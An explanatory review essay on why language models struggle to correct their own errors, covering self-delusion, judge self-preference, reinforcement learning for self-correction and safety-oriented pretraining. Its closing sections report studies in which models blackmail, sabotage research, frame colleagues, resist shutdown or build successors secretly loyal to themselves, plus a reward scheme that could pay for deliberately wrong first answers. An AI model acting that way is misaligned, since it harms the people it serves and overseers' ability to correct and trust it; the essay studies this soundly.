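Besides a lack of examples, another possible cause is what a model infers from words it wrote itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes how these inferences can go wrong even when the model predicts its training text perfectly.

Suppose that either method A or method B solves each problem of a certain type, and each is right half the time. A tutor with an answer sheet picks the right one 90% of the time. Someone who reads "use A" in the tutor's line and knows nothing else should conclude that

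P(A is right | the tutor picked A) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

A model trained on enough of these transcripts learns to make this inference, which is correct for transcripts. When the model then writes the tutor's line for a new problem, it has no answer sheet and no evidence for either method. It picks A at random, so its confidence in A should stay at 50%. But the text now contains "use A" where a tutor's choice would be, and if the model treats that line like the ones in the transcripts, its confidence rises to 90% even though it has gained no information about the problem.

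The mistake then makes any later check less likely to change the model's method. Suppose a check fails 20% of the time when method A is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. If the check fails, the model should divide the odds that A is right by three. A model that started at 50% should then drop to 25% and switch to B. One that started at 90% drops only to 75% and keeps A, so it doesn't correct itself even though it ran the check and took account of the failure.

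In the original example, a prize is in one of two boxes and a frog in the other. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that has learned from the expert's records but can't see where the prize is picks a box at random, then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. To avoid it, the model must treat its own choice as an intervention, written do(A), rather than as an observation, because a random choice of box is not evidence of where the prize is.

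They also simulated a row of five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the model chose the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In one run, an imitator that treated its own choices as the expert's played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, though it paid out in only five of them. This can happen because each time the imitator chooses machine 3, it multiplies the odds that this machine is better than any particular rival by six (0.6/0.1), while a loss divides them by only three (0.75/0.25). Choosing the machine and losing therefore still doubles those odds. In each of three runs where the imitator treated its choices as interventions, it settled mainly on the best machine.

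More transcripts wouldn't solve this. The training would have to show what the expert does after the *learner's* choice, but a transcript only shows what followed the expert's. A different transcript in which the expert made the same choice as the learner is no substitute, because the expert may have made it for a reason the learner can't see. The remedy resembles DAgger, in which the expert advises the learner on situations the learner itself has reached. But DAgger is meant for unfamiliar situations, and its advantage shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. Self-delusion remains however well the learner predicts, as long as the expert knows something that isn't in the transcript.

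When the tutor has the answers, as Macina's teachers did, the tutor knows something that the transcript may leave out. If a model writes both parts and has the tutor say "good, that's right", it may treat that as evidence that someone has checked the answer. If it writes "look again" after a correct sum, it may start looking for a mistake that doesn't exist. The problem doesn't arise when the record contains everything the expert knew, which is one reason Lampinen's agents could learn to experiment from other people's experiments.

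For the same reason, self-delusion explains some failures better than others. The sum 1 + 1 involves no hidden information, so a model that reads "3" in its own reply has good reason to conclude that the writer made a mistake. Its failure to correct the error is easier to explain by a lack of examples in which writers go back and correct themselves. Self-delusion is more plausible when the model is unsure of a fact or a method and has to guess.

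*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing this. The study asked Google's Gemma 3 to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, gave it advice from a fictional second model, and then asked for a final answer. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Some of the changes in the hidden condition were random variation between two attempts, but seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it. This is the same effect as the move from 50% towards 90% in the example, because a model's own guess adds no new information about the city.

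The difference disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues presented the visible answer as another model's. Self-delusion as Ortega and colleagues describe it doesn't predict this, because an answer from another informed source should also count as evidence. The models seem to also have a tendency to stay consistent with their own answers. They also gave far more weight to advice that contradicted their answers than to advice that agreed. Such a model can keep its answer too often when nobody objects, yet change it too readily when somebody does, so a model that corrects many errors after a cue may also abandon right answers.

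### Training on the model's own output

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give an example of self-delusion in a language model. When asked who wrote a research paper, the model doesn't know and guesses "Maxwell". The text it continues from now names Maxwell as the author, so it elaborates on the mistake as though it had looked the name up.

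They argue that training a model on its own output can fix this, and they tested the idea with a game. A player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches, flipping one per turn. Ten of the switches have the same correct setting in every game, and the other five change. A small model first learned from experts who knew the whole code and never needed a second try. It could learn the ten fixed settings but had to guess the rest. Because the experts always opened the lock, the model also predicted that its own guesses would open it.

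Douglas and colleagues then had the model play, labelled the games in which the lock stayed shut as failures, and trained it on these records. Their measure of delusion, which compares the model's predictions of success with actual outcomes, fell from 1.3863 to 0.1773. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the training improved the model's monitoring, because its predictions now allowed for the possibility that it had failed, but did not improve its control.

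The labels were essential because, as Ortega and colleagues warn, a model's delusions grow stronger if it retrains on its own text as though other people had written it. Training on a record in which the model guesses "Maxwell" and then writes three confident paragraphs about Maxwell would do harm. The padlock records helped because they showed what happened after each guess, as reinforcement learning results also do.

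Douglas and colleagues describe a related problem in which the hidden factor is the player's own skill. In a three-round card game, playing three diamonds always wins, while opening with a heart wins half the time whatever follows. A model trained on players who choose at random then has to imitate the winners. It opens with a heart two-thirds of the time, because most of the random players who opened with a diamond went on to lose. The prediction is accurate for those players, but the model itself would have won if it had opened with a diamond.

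Something similar could discourage self-correction. If most pupils who start revising an answer do it badly, a model that imitates successful pupils may avoid starting a revision, even one it would have done well. In noughts and crosses, two rounds of training on its own games raised a model's average score when playing first from 0.71 to 0.83, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. All of these models were tiny, and the theory's treatment of self-delusion covers only a single step, so these games don't show how much of a large model's tendency to stick with its answers has this cause.

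### A spectral theory

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation that doesn't rely on training examples or hidden knowledge. They track how a small disturbance to a model's internal state changes as the model writes. Such disturbances tend to grow if a number called the spectral radius, ρ, is above 1, and to die away if it is below 1. Their central theorem is that a model has the blind spot if and only if ρ is at least 1.

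The theory has serious problems. It explains the difference between the two kinds of error by treating the user's errors as fixed text and the model's as disturbances that arise while the model writes. But in Tsui's experiment, the researcher inserted both errors as fixed text. The quantity ρ also describes the model as a whole, so it can't by itself explain why the same error has different effects in different turns.

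The treatment of "Wait" is also inconsistent. According to the theory, a cue works if its strength exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). This condition constrains the strength only when ρ is below 1, where the theory predicts no blind spot, and Petrova and Vejsiu call it vacuous elsewhere. In their proof, they derive that the strength must be below this value but then conclude the opposite. To reproduce Tsui's 89.3%, they assume that ρ is 0.95, although they report values between 1.08 and 1.42 for the text models with a blind spot.

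The reported values of ρ were 1.31 and 1.22 for two models trained on ordinary examples, which had a large blind spot, and 0.81 and 0.74 for two trained with reinforcement learning, which did not. But with two models in each group, almost any property that differs between the two kinds of training would show the same pattern.

### Judging one's own work

Finding a mistake also requires judging the work impartially. Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers, so many researchers have examined whether these judges favor their own answers. In the usual test, a judge sees two answers in a new conversation without being told who wrote them. Any bias must then come from the text, perhaps because its style is familiar, and not from the turn it appears in.

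A model judging answers may prefer its own because it is better, so researchers test for bias by looking at cases where the judge votes for its own wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, pointed out a flaw in this method. The judge probably finds these questions hard, so it may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, whoever wrote them. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge voted for that. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control.

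The remaining effect was concentrated in larger models. On general-knowledge questions that it had answered wrongly, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own answer 65.4% of its vote on average, 23.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B showed no meaningful difference. Similarly, for natural mistakes, much of a model's apparent blindness to its own errors is difficulty with the question.

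The newest studies disagree about how common the remaining bias is. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that eight of 20 models favored their own answers, nine marked them down and three did neither. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own text over other models' and describes the effect in earlier work as small, uneven and mostly a matter of style. A month later, *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reported that most judges it tested favored answers from their own model or its close relatives, compared with both human ratings and unrelated judges. Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) proposes comparing how a model ranks its own answer with how outside judges rank it, which avoids rewarding or penalizing models that write well.

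Style can't be the whole explanation either. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced judges' preference for their own answers, but the preference returned when they removed differences in style more thoroughly. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found a stronger bias when the judge recognized an answer as its own, and some bias even when the judge found the answers equally predictable.

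*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) connects this research with the blind spot. Models rated the same work as more correct when it appeared in their own turn, especially when they had actually written it. Neither extra reasoning nor telling them who wrote it made much difference. Reasoning models may therefore be less impartial than Tsui's test suggests, because the errors in that test were never their own. A developer can reduce the bias by moving the answer into a new conversation, where the model treats it as someone else's. The model then acts as a tutor, as it learned to do from tutoring dialogues, but someone else has to decide that the answer needs checking.

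## What practice on the model's own mistakes adds

If a model could learn to correct itself just by reading other people's corrections, practice on its own mistakes should add little. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind compared the two kinds of training. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, solve 500 problems from MATH. After each answer, they told it that there might be an error and asked it to correct any error. The wording was the same after right and wrong answers, so it didn't reveal whether an answer was right, and the test could detect a model that changes right and wrong answers alike, as Carla does.

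Before any special training, the model's accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second, because it corrected 23 wrong answers but made 79 right ones wrong.

### Fine-tuning on recorded corrections

The researchers first tried to fix this by fine-tuning the model in several ways on many of its own two-attempt solutions. One version used only solutions in which the model had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Another paired a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem, as though the second were a revision of the first. The table compares these with the reinforcement learning they developed afterwards.

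| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 23 | 79 |
| Successful repairs | 55.4% | 41.2% | 27 | 98 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 27 | 18 |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Two-stage reinforcement learning | 60.0% | 64.4% | 29 | 7 |

Training on successful repairs made the model change even more right answers to wrong ones, understandably, since every example ended in a change. Training on paired answers worked better. Accuracy rose 1.8 points between attempts, but nearly all of the improvement over the original model came from leaving right answers alone. When the researchers added examples in which both answers were right, the model stopped correcting wrong answers as well as spoiling right ones.

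Kumar and colleagues identified two separate failures. One is distribution shift, the problem DAgger addresses, in which the learner encounters mistakes unlike those in its training records. During the paired training, they tested the model on a fixed set of first answers from the original model and on first answers it had just written itself. As training went on, the model got better at correcting the fixed set but worse at correcting its own answers. The records came from an earlier state of the same model, so the mistakes in them were much closer to its own than a pupil's would be.

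The same thing happened with programs. After paired fine-tuning, Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%. But revising its own programs on HumanEval, a set of coding problems, now lowered its accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%, whereas before the training revision had raised it from 53.7% to 56.7%.

The other failure is that the fine-tuned models often repeated their first answer with few or no edits. Fine-tuning had somewhat improved their first attempts, and copying a good first attempt is a safe way to produce a good second one.

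### Reinforcement learning over two attempts

Reinforcement learning deals with distribution shift, because the model always practises on mistakes it has just made. It doesn't deal with collapse. When Kumar and colleagues simply rewarded right second answers, both attempts improved together and the difference between them stayed small. A model that solves a training problem at once and copies its answer earns the same reward as one that makes a mistake and repairs it. They therefore split the training into two stages:

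1. Reward right second answers, but penalize the model if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. It can then earn more only by revising better.
2. Reward both answers, and add a bonus to the second.

The bonus is

b = α(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. A repair earns α, spoiling a right answer costs α, and an unchanged result earns nothing extra. Taken literally, this scheme has an odd consequence. Two right answers earn 2 in total and a repaired mistake earns 1 + α, so a model would do best to get the first answer wrong on purpose. That doesn't seem to have happened in mathematics, where first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus.

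The original model lost 11.2 points between attempts, while the trained model gained 4.4, an improvement of 15.6. Of those points, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The trained model corrected only six more wrong answers than the original, though it also had fewer to correct. It corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from about 10%, and made 2% of its right ones wrong, down from 30%. In mathematics, then, practice mainly taught the model when to leave an answer unchanged. On HumanEval the improvement was 9.1 points, mostly from extra corrections.

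The revisions were also better than fresh attempts. Taking the most common answer among 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while taking it among 16 solutions and a revision of each raised accuracy by 10.5.

The type of practice also mattered. Kumar and colleagues trained another copy of the model with rewards for single answers only. It had the highest first-attempt accuracy of all, 61.8%, but fell to 59.4% when it revised its answers. Even the successful version revised only when instructed to, so the experiment is about cued correction.

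### Knowing how and knowing when

Practice might have created the skill of revising, or it might have brought out something the model had already picked up from its reading. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to separate these possibilities by rebuilding the performance of reasoning models out of their base models. Their method has three steps:

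1. Use the reasoning model's internal states to sort the sentences of its working into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking an intermediate result.
2. For each kind, find a direction in the base model's internal state that pushes it towards that sort of step.
3. Let the base model write. Wherever the two models would choose different next tokens, use the reasoning model's state to decide which sort of step is due, and give the base model the matching push.

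The base model still generates the text, but the reasoning model determines when it is steered. If this combination performs nearly as well as the reasoning model alone, the base model must already have been able to take most of the steps.

For four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, this closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model on three sets of mathematics problems. For four models fine-tuned on the recorded reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the researchers report that it closed 11% of the gap, but averaging their published results for all three sets gives a figure closer to 8%. The clearest comparison is between two reasoning models trained from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which scored about 61% on one set. With pushes timed by the reinforcement-trained model, the base model scored 81.8%, compared with 95.8% for the reinforcement-trained model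 itself. With pushes timed by the model trained on R1's reasoning, it scored 66.4%, compared with 97.5% for that model.

With the reinforcement-trained models, the program pushed on only about 5% to 12% of tokens. When the researchers replaced the learned directions with random ones in two of these pairs, the base models did worse than with no pushes.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while imitating another model's reasoning adds new ones. That would mean reading can teach more than Kumar's results suggest. A base model could learn from text how to check a sum and lack only the timing. But timing is most of the difference between correcting a mistake without a cue and correcting it with one. Here the timing came from a model that had practised, so the pushes given to the base model worked as cues, like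 "Wait" but based on much more information.

The conclusion is less secure than the percentages make it look. The researchers found the directions by training them to reproduce the reasoning model's next tokens, so the directions may carry some of that model's knowledge as well as its timing. They also accept that the figure for imitation may be low because they didn't find the right directions. The unaided Qwen2.5-32B base model scored slightly lower on grade-school problems than the 7-billion-parameter one (69.5% against 71.5%), which is strange. Something other than mathematics was probably lowering its score, perhaps the way it set out its answers, and the pushes may have fixed that.

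All four reinforcement-trained models also started from Qwen2.5, so the steps may have come from other models' reasoning in Qwen2.5's unreleased pretraining text.

### The habits that practice needs

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit only if the model sometimes shows it. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates how much this matters with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two small base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started with similarly low scores. After identical training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

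The researchers looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: verifying results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before training. To test whether this was the cause, they fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to show particular habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or outperformed Qwen. When the examples contained only filler of the same length, Llama stayed at 30% to 35%, so extra room to write wasn't enough. Every successful mixture included backtracking, so the experiment doesn't show whether verification would have worked without it.

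Examples that reached wrong answers worked just as well, provided they contained the habits. It seems that a model can learn the outward form of checking from text where the checking failed, and that practice then makes it useful. Training on Dev's "let me check" might still help, if a reward later favored the occasions on which the model really checked. Gandhi and colleagues counted habits and right answers, but they didn't measure whether the models backtracked more after wrong steps than after right ones.

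Another of their experiments tested the effect of pretraining data. Verification and backtracking were rare in a sample of 200,000 mathematical documents. The researchers picked out documents that contained these habits, used Qwen2.5-32B to rewrite them as questions with worked thoughts and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. They trained a control copy on documents without the habits, rewritten in the same way. After the same reinforcement learning, the first copy matched Qwen and the control improved little.

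Qwen2.5-32B rewrote both collections, so the writer's style is less likely to explain the result here than it was with the dialogues Llama wrote for Akter and colleagues. The reading evidently determined whether practice worked or stalled. But the text showed people working through problems, and nobody has run the same comparison with tutors' lines in place of the solver's second thoughts.

Qwen also changed how it checked its work. At first it wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later in training it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on the failures. This is a little like a child's private speech fading as a task gets easier, though a model that has learned to run through combinations has less need to judge each one.

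Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, kept the pupils' problems from the tutoring conversations that Macina and colleagues had collected, but dropped the tutor. They had OpenAI models write solutions in which the solver notices and corrects mistakes. These solutions began in English, passed through a mixture of languages and ended in Korean. The researchers used them to adjust a small number of units that three models rely on to process Korean, then trained the models with reinforcement learning.

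Each model was shown its own wrong solutions to 100 problems from each of two sets of Korean mathematics problems. With reinforcement learning alone, the models corrected 2% to 29% of these solutions. With the fine-tuning first, they corrected 53% to 71% in five of the six combinations of model and problem set. In the sixth, Qwen3-8B on grade-school problems, the rate rose only from 2% to 4%.

Before this training, the models could already correct many mistakes in English. Llama-3.1-8B scored 68% on a related test in English and 35% in Korean. Kim and colleagues therefore think the fine-tuning let the models use an existing ability on Korean problems. Their main test contained only wrong answers, so we can't tell whether the models also became more likely to abandon correct work. They also don't report the same measure for models that had the fine-tuning without the reinforcement learning,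 so we can't tell how much each contributed.

### Small models with teachers

These experiments gave models a great deal of text before they practised. BabyLM, an annual competition to train models on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, has tried responsive teaching much earlier in training. In 2025 it opened an interaction track, in which a larger model could respond to whatever the small one wrote. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores were generally higher in the track where models only read. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organizers closed the interaction track as a separate contest the next year because it had drawn too few entries and none had beaten the models that only read.

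Entrants in a competition choose their own designs, so it isn't a controlled experiment. The tests also cover things like grammar and general knowledge, not self-correction. Still, responding to the learner's own words was clearly not an easy way to improve its language.

One of the winning entries did find a large benefit from interaction. In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) had a small model write 331,200 stories, which a larger model scored for readability, coherence and creativity. After this practice, a model that had read 90 million words scored better than one that had read 500 million and not practised. The researchers estimate that one million words of interaction replaced 410 million words of reading. That million includes only the words the small model was given to read, not the up to 100 tokens it wrote per story, or as many as 33 million in all.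 The model that judged its progress was also the one that had trained it.

Here too, the benefit depended on how much text a model had already been trained on. A model trained on only 20 million words learned to write longer stories, but their scores stayed near zero throughout the practice. Of the models with more prior training, those trained on 90 and 200 million words improved the most.

In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a teacher model rewrite the student's replies in a conversation instead of scoring them, then trained the student to prefer the rewritten versions to its own. The conversations became somewhat more cohesive, but human judges found none of them appropriate or coherent. The researchers also tried a teacher that adjusted the difficulty of its language in fixed steps, which added little. They suggest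 that demonstrations show a learner what to say but not when or why to say it. Their experiment can't establish this, because the two versions used different teachers and both trained the student on comparisons with its own replies.

Interaction has looked more useful for narrower skills. In *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, Ma (2024) found that models learned words faster when they both made their own attempts and saw a teacher's demonstrations, and that they learned best the words they had tried most often.

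### A reward and a tutor's hint

Ana's tutor pointed at the 15. A reward for right answers would have told her only that 715 was wrong. In a common form of reinforcement learning, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) set out in *ScRPO*, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and each gets the value

A = (r − m) / s,

where r is its reward, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation. Suppose a model tries 47 plus 38 eight times and gets it right twice. Then m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the whole of a wrong answer less probable, including any steps that were correct. If all eight answers are wrong, every r equals m and the model learns nothing from the problem. A contingent tutor would give more help at exactly that point.

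Li and colleagues saved a model's wrong answers to problems that it solved between a third and two-thirds of the time. At intervals they showed the model these answers, told it that it had failed, and asked it to analyze what went wrong and try again. When the new answer was right, training reinforced only the words of the analysis. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the method raised average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems by 2.3 points for a small model and 1.4 for a larger one. However, the model had to write its own hint in the analysis, and the reward depended only on whether a right answer followed.

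Turning help into a score can reverse its effect, as Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) found in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* They trained small models on up to 10 million words of adults' speech to children. The models then produced their own utterances, and programs trained on real conversations scored each one by how a caregiver would likely react. Each version of the experiment rewarded a different reaction.

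Rewarding utterances whose structure a caregiver would reuse raised the estimated chance that a model's sentence was grammatical by 6 to 8 percentage points. Penalizing utterances likely to draw a "what?" raised it by 3 to 5 points. But rewarding utterances that would get a reply close in meaning lowered it by 6 to 9 points.

Liu and colleagues suggest that this happened because caregivers often repeat a child's faulty sentence in its correct form. If a boy says "he goed home" and his mother answers "yes, he went home", he hears the correct verb form. A program that scores only how closely her reply matches his meaning would count "goed" as a success.

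## Reading about restraint and showing restraint

Caregivers correct children's conduct as well as their grammar, telling them to wait their turn and to admit when they break a cup. Following such rules when nobody is watching is also self-regulation. Suppose Ana's tutor leaves the room during a test, with the answer sheet face up on the table. Ana knows that she shouldn't look, and she could explain why. But unlike getting a sum wrong, looking would benefit her, because she would get full marks. She therefore has to resist a temptation as well as notice a fault.

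Pretraining data already includes a lot of text about restraint, and several research groups have added more to see whether models behave better. Most of their tests count how often a model refuses a harmful request or turns down a tempting but harmful option. As with Carla's corrections, a high count means little if the model also refuses harmless requests.

### Explained refusals and moral lessons

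Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and used language models to turn the harmful parts into three kinds of new text:

- Rewritten passages explain the harm in milder material (scores 1 to 3). In one example, the caption of a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a child asks a parent about the picture.
- Explained refusals come from the worst material (scores 4 and 5). One speaker asks for something harmful, and the other politely declines and gives a reason. The speakers sometimes have roles such as student and teacher.
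- Moral education turns those refusals into articles about the ethics of the request.

The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. Before post-training, the rate was 44% for a model pretrained on ordinary text and 11% for one pretrained on the safety material. Post-training that included examples of refusals brought both rates close to zero. The difference returned when the researchers fine-tuned the models on grade-school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety. The table gives the rates after this fine-tuning.

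| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus explained refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Some of the reading's effect therefore lasted through two rounds of later training. The safety material also didn't make the models less helpful on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics, so they hadn't simply learned to refuse everything.

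Maini and colleagues write that moral education brought the largest gain and that the model "begins to internalize principles". But by their own figures, moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 points, less than the refusals (8.5) or the rewritten passages (10.2). The refusals already contained reasons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an explanation from that of an example. A comparison with unexplained refusals would have helped.

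The study reached its lowest rate, about 8%, only with the help of a separate program. During pretraining, the researchers had inserted a warning tag at scattered points in harmful passages. When the finished model generated text, the program checked how likely the tag was to come next and discarded the riskier half of the possible continuations. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the model's predictions of the tag were monitoring, and the program's filtering was control.

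In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) inserted a verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe", after every hundred words or so of pretraining text, and ended the text after an "Unsafe". With matching post-training, the model learned to judge its own output in the same way and stop when it judged the output unsafe. It recognized 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for a model that had seen verdicts only in post-training. After the researchers fine-tuned it on harmful examples, it complied with 7% of harmful requests, while a standard model complied with more than 75%.

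However, the researchers had mixed a few examples from the model's original post-training into the harmful examples and ended every prompt with the marker that opens a verdict. Without these two precautions, the rate rose to 79.5%. The marker is a cue, much like "Wait", although the comparison doesn't show how much of the protection came from it. The verdicts also came at regular intervals, so the model never had to detect on its own that something needed checking.

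### How the training text portrays AI

A chatbot's developers usually tell it that it is an AI assistant. If it has read mostly about scheming machines, it may predict that an AI assistant would scheme, and act accordingly. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. Two models read extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

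The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good option and a harmful one that would help an AI keep its goals, gain power or avoid being shut down. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The extra documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503. The table shows how often the base models chose the harmful option.

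| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples evidently carried over to situations they hadn't described. Much of the benefit remained after the models went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read ordinary text. The effect of the bad examples did not last, and after post-training the model that had read them behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text.

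Maini and colleagues compare their method to a sheltered childhood and argue that harmful lessons absorbed early are the hardest to remove. Tice and colleagues' results give less reason to think good lessons must come early. When the good documents appeared throughout pretraining, the post-trained model chose the harmful option 13.2% of the time. When they appeared only in the last 1% of training before post-training, it did so 15.2% of the time, although there were about a tenth as many of them.

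The bigger uncertainty is that these questions may not measure conduct. Choosing between two written options is like answering a quiz about whether one would look at the answer sheet. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that they measured propensities "rather than execution", because their models were too weak for realistic tasks. Their post-training also left out reinforcement learning, so they did not test whether the benefit survives it.

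### Reasons in place of a list

Anthropic is relying heavily on explanation to guide Claude's behavior. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company was replacing a list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response, with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. Anthropic uses the resulting document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in training. It gives reasons for most of its guidance and keeps firm rules for a few especially high-stakes cases.

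Its researchers have published evidence for the approach. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations in which it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague for a crime. It did something of the kind 22% of the time. They then fine-tuned copies of it on different examples:

| Training examples | Harmful actions |
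|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| An AI turns down a similar temptation | 15% |
| An AI turns it down and discusses its values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | about 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | about 1% |

The AI behaved well in every example of the first two kinds, so the large difference in their effects must come from something else in the examples. The reasons are the obvious candidate, but the examples may also have differed in tone and attitude. To get examples with reasons, the researchers told the model that wrote them to be transparent, respect rules and leave final decisions to humans, then deleted this instruction before training.

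The advice examples used only 3 million tokens, about a twenty-eighth as many as the largest set of temptations, and resembled the test much less. The model trained on them also did better on a broader set of tests, which is good evidence that the training generalized. But the quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%. The unrevised answers presumably gave reasons too, so an explanation has to be good to have much effect.

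Here a model practised tutoring and its own behaviour improved, whereas Tsui's models corrected users' errors but not their own. One likely reason is that the assistant both gave the good advice and faced the temptation in the test, while the tutor and pupil in a tutoring transcript are different people. Claude Sonnet 4 had also been through extensive post-training, so it already had a character for the advice to improve.

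Kutasov and colleagues came closer to testing reading alone when they trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems. After some ordinary chat training, the model's blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents. In a separate test, a model that had read documents about the constitution kept its advantage through reinforcement learning. That training rewarded harmless behavior, though, so it didn't train the model to act against what it had read.

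The effect also depended on the character. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

### Endorsing a charter and following it

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) examined when such reading stops working. Midtraining is a late stage of pretraining, and here it used 190 million tokens about an invented shipping business. Some models read about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others about dispatchers who maximize profit. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 decisions about which crew to send. In every decision, the charter and profit favored the same crew, so the examples didn't show which motive was right.

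In the test, the two motives conflicted. A model with about 110 billion parameters that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning after changing 164 of the examples (2%) so that the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it could still state the rules and endorsed them about as often as before.

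With the conflicting examples, the model also followed the charter much less often as the approved crew became more expensive, whereas without them it kept to the charter even as the price rose.

The reading did have an effect, since it determined what the model did when the conflicting examples were absent. But those 164 examples were the only ones in fine-tuning that showed which motive should win. A new employee who read the company's charter and then watched the manager ignore it 164 times might learn to ignore it too, but would probably stop praising it or at least notice the contradiction.

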